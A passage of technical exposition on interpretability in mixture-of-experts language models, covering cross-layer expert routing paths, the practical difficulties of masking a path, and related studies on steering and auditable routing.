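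A path through several layers can have a large effect even if the particular combination of experts doesn't matter. If the right expert in each of 16 layers independently made religious words 1.2 times as likely, together they would make those words 18 times as likely. In their small models, Ternovtsii and Bilak found that the effects of experts in different layers nearly add up. Researchers could test whether the combination matters by replacing half of the experts in the religion path with experts from the money path. Most of the effect on religious words should disappear if the path is the unit, whereas about half should remain, on a logarithmic scale, if the experts act separately.

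The results for other models were mixed. The religion path had only a slight effect in OLMoE, 1.3 times that of a random path, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it did worse than a random path. The clock-time path affected digits in OLMoE only when the researchers kept the total weight of the selected experts at its normal level.

### What it would take to mask a path

None of these studies masked a whole path. Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected expert from the religion or time path, and this did not selectively harm the concept. They leave removing whole paths to future work.

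Masking every expert on the path would affect far too many tokens. If each expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on one token in eight and the layers choose independently, masking one expert in each of nine layers would affect about 70% of all tokens, while the full path might occur only a few times in ten million. A precise mask would have to switch off the experts only for tokens that take all or most of the path.

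A token's full path is known only after the experts on it have run, which is too late to mask them. The model could process each token once to record the path and again with the mask, but this would roughly double the computation. A concept also probably uses many paths, some of which may never have occurred in the researchers' sample. To catch those paths, the researchers could accept partial matches. If routing were independent across layers, only about three random tokens in a million would match five or more of the nine experts on a given path. Real routing is not independent, so they would have to measure the number of accidental matches.

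Masking also changes the path that a token takes afterwards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between two answers. Adding up the measured effects of single replacements identified 69% of the five most influential combinations, out of 32, for Qwen and 77% for Gemma. The effects of single replacements are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to the effects of combinations.

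When Xu and colleagues kept the experts in later layers fixed, the average effect was still over 90% as large, and predictions based on gradients became almost exact. Changes in which later experts were used therefore added little to the average effect but made individual effects much harder to predict. Someone masking a path could also hold the later experts fixed, but this would prevent the model from responding to the change as it normally does.

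Steering only within the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the router leaves the choice of experts in the edited layer unchanged. With this approach, Zhang and colleagues raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 41.0% to 58.6%.

Developers could also build models whose routing is easier to follow across layers. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) give the routers, but not the experts, a list of 128 numbers that each layer updates. The list's contribution to any later router score is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier updates, so part of a routing decision can be traced to those updates. Suppressing an update changed both later routing and the model's output. However, the numbers need not stand for any concept.

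Gu and colleagues reduce the number of paths by having blocks of four layers share one router. In one experiment, they restricted a model with shared routers to 500 paths for most of its training, and it scored about as well on eight benchmarks as it did without the restriction (48.9% against 48.7%). Researchers could label and mask 500 paths one by one, but an average path would process 0.2% of all tokens, far too many for most single concepts.
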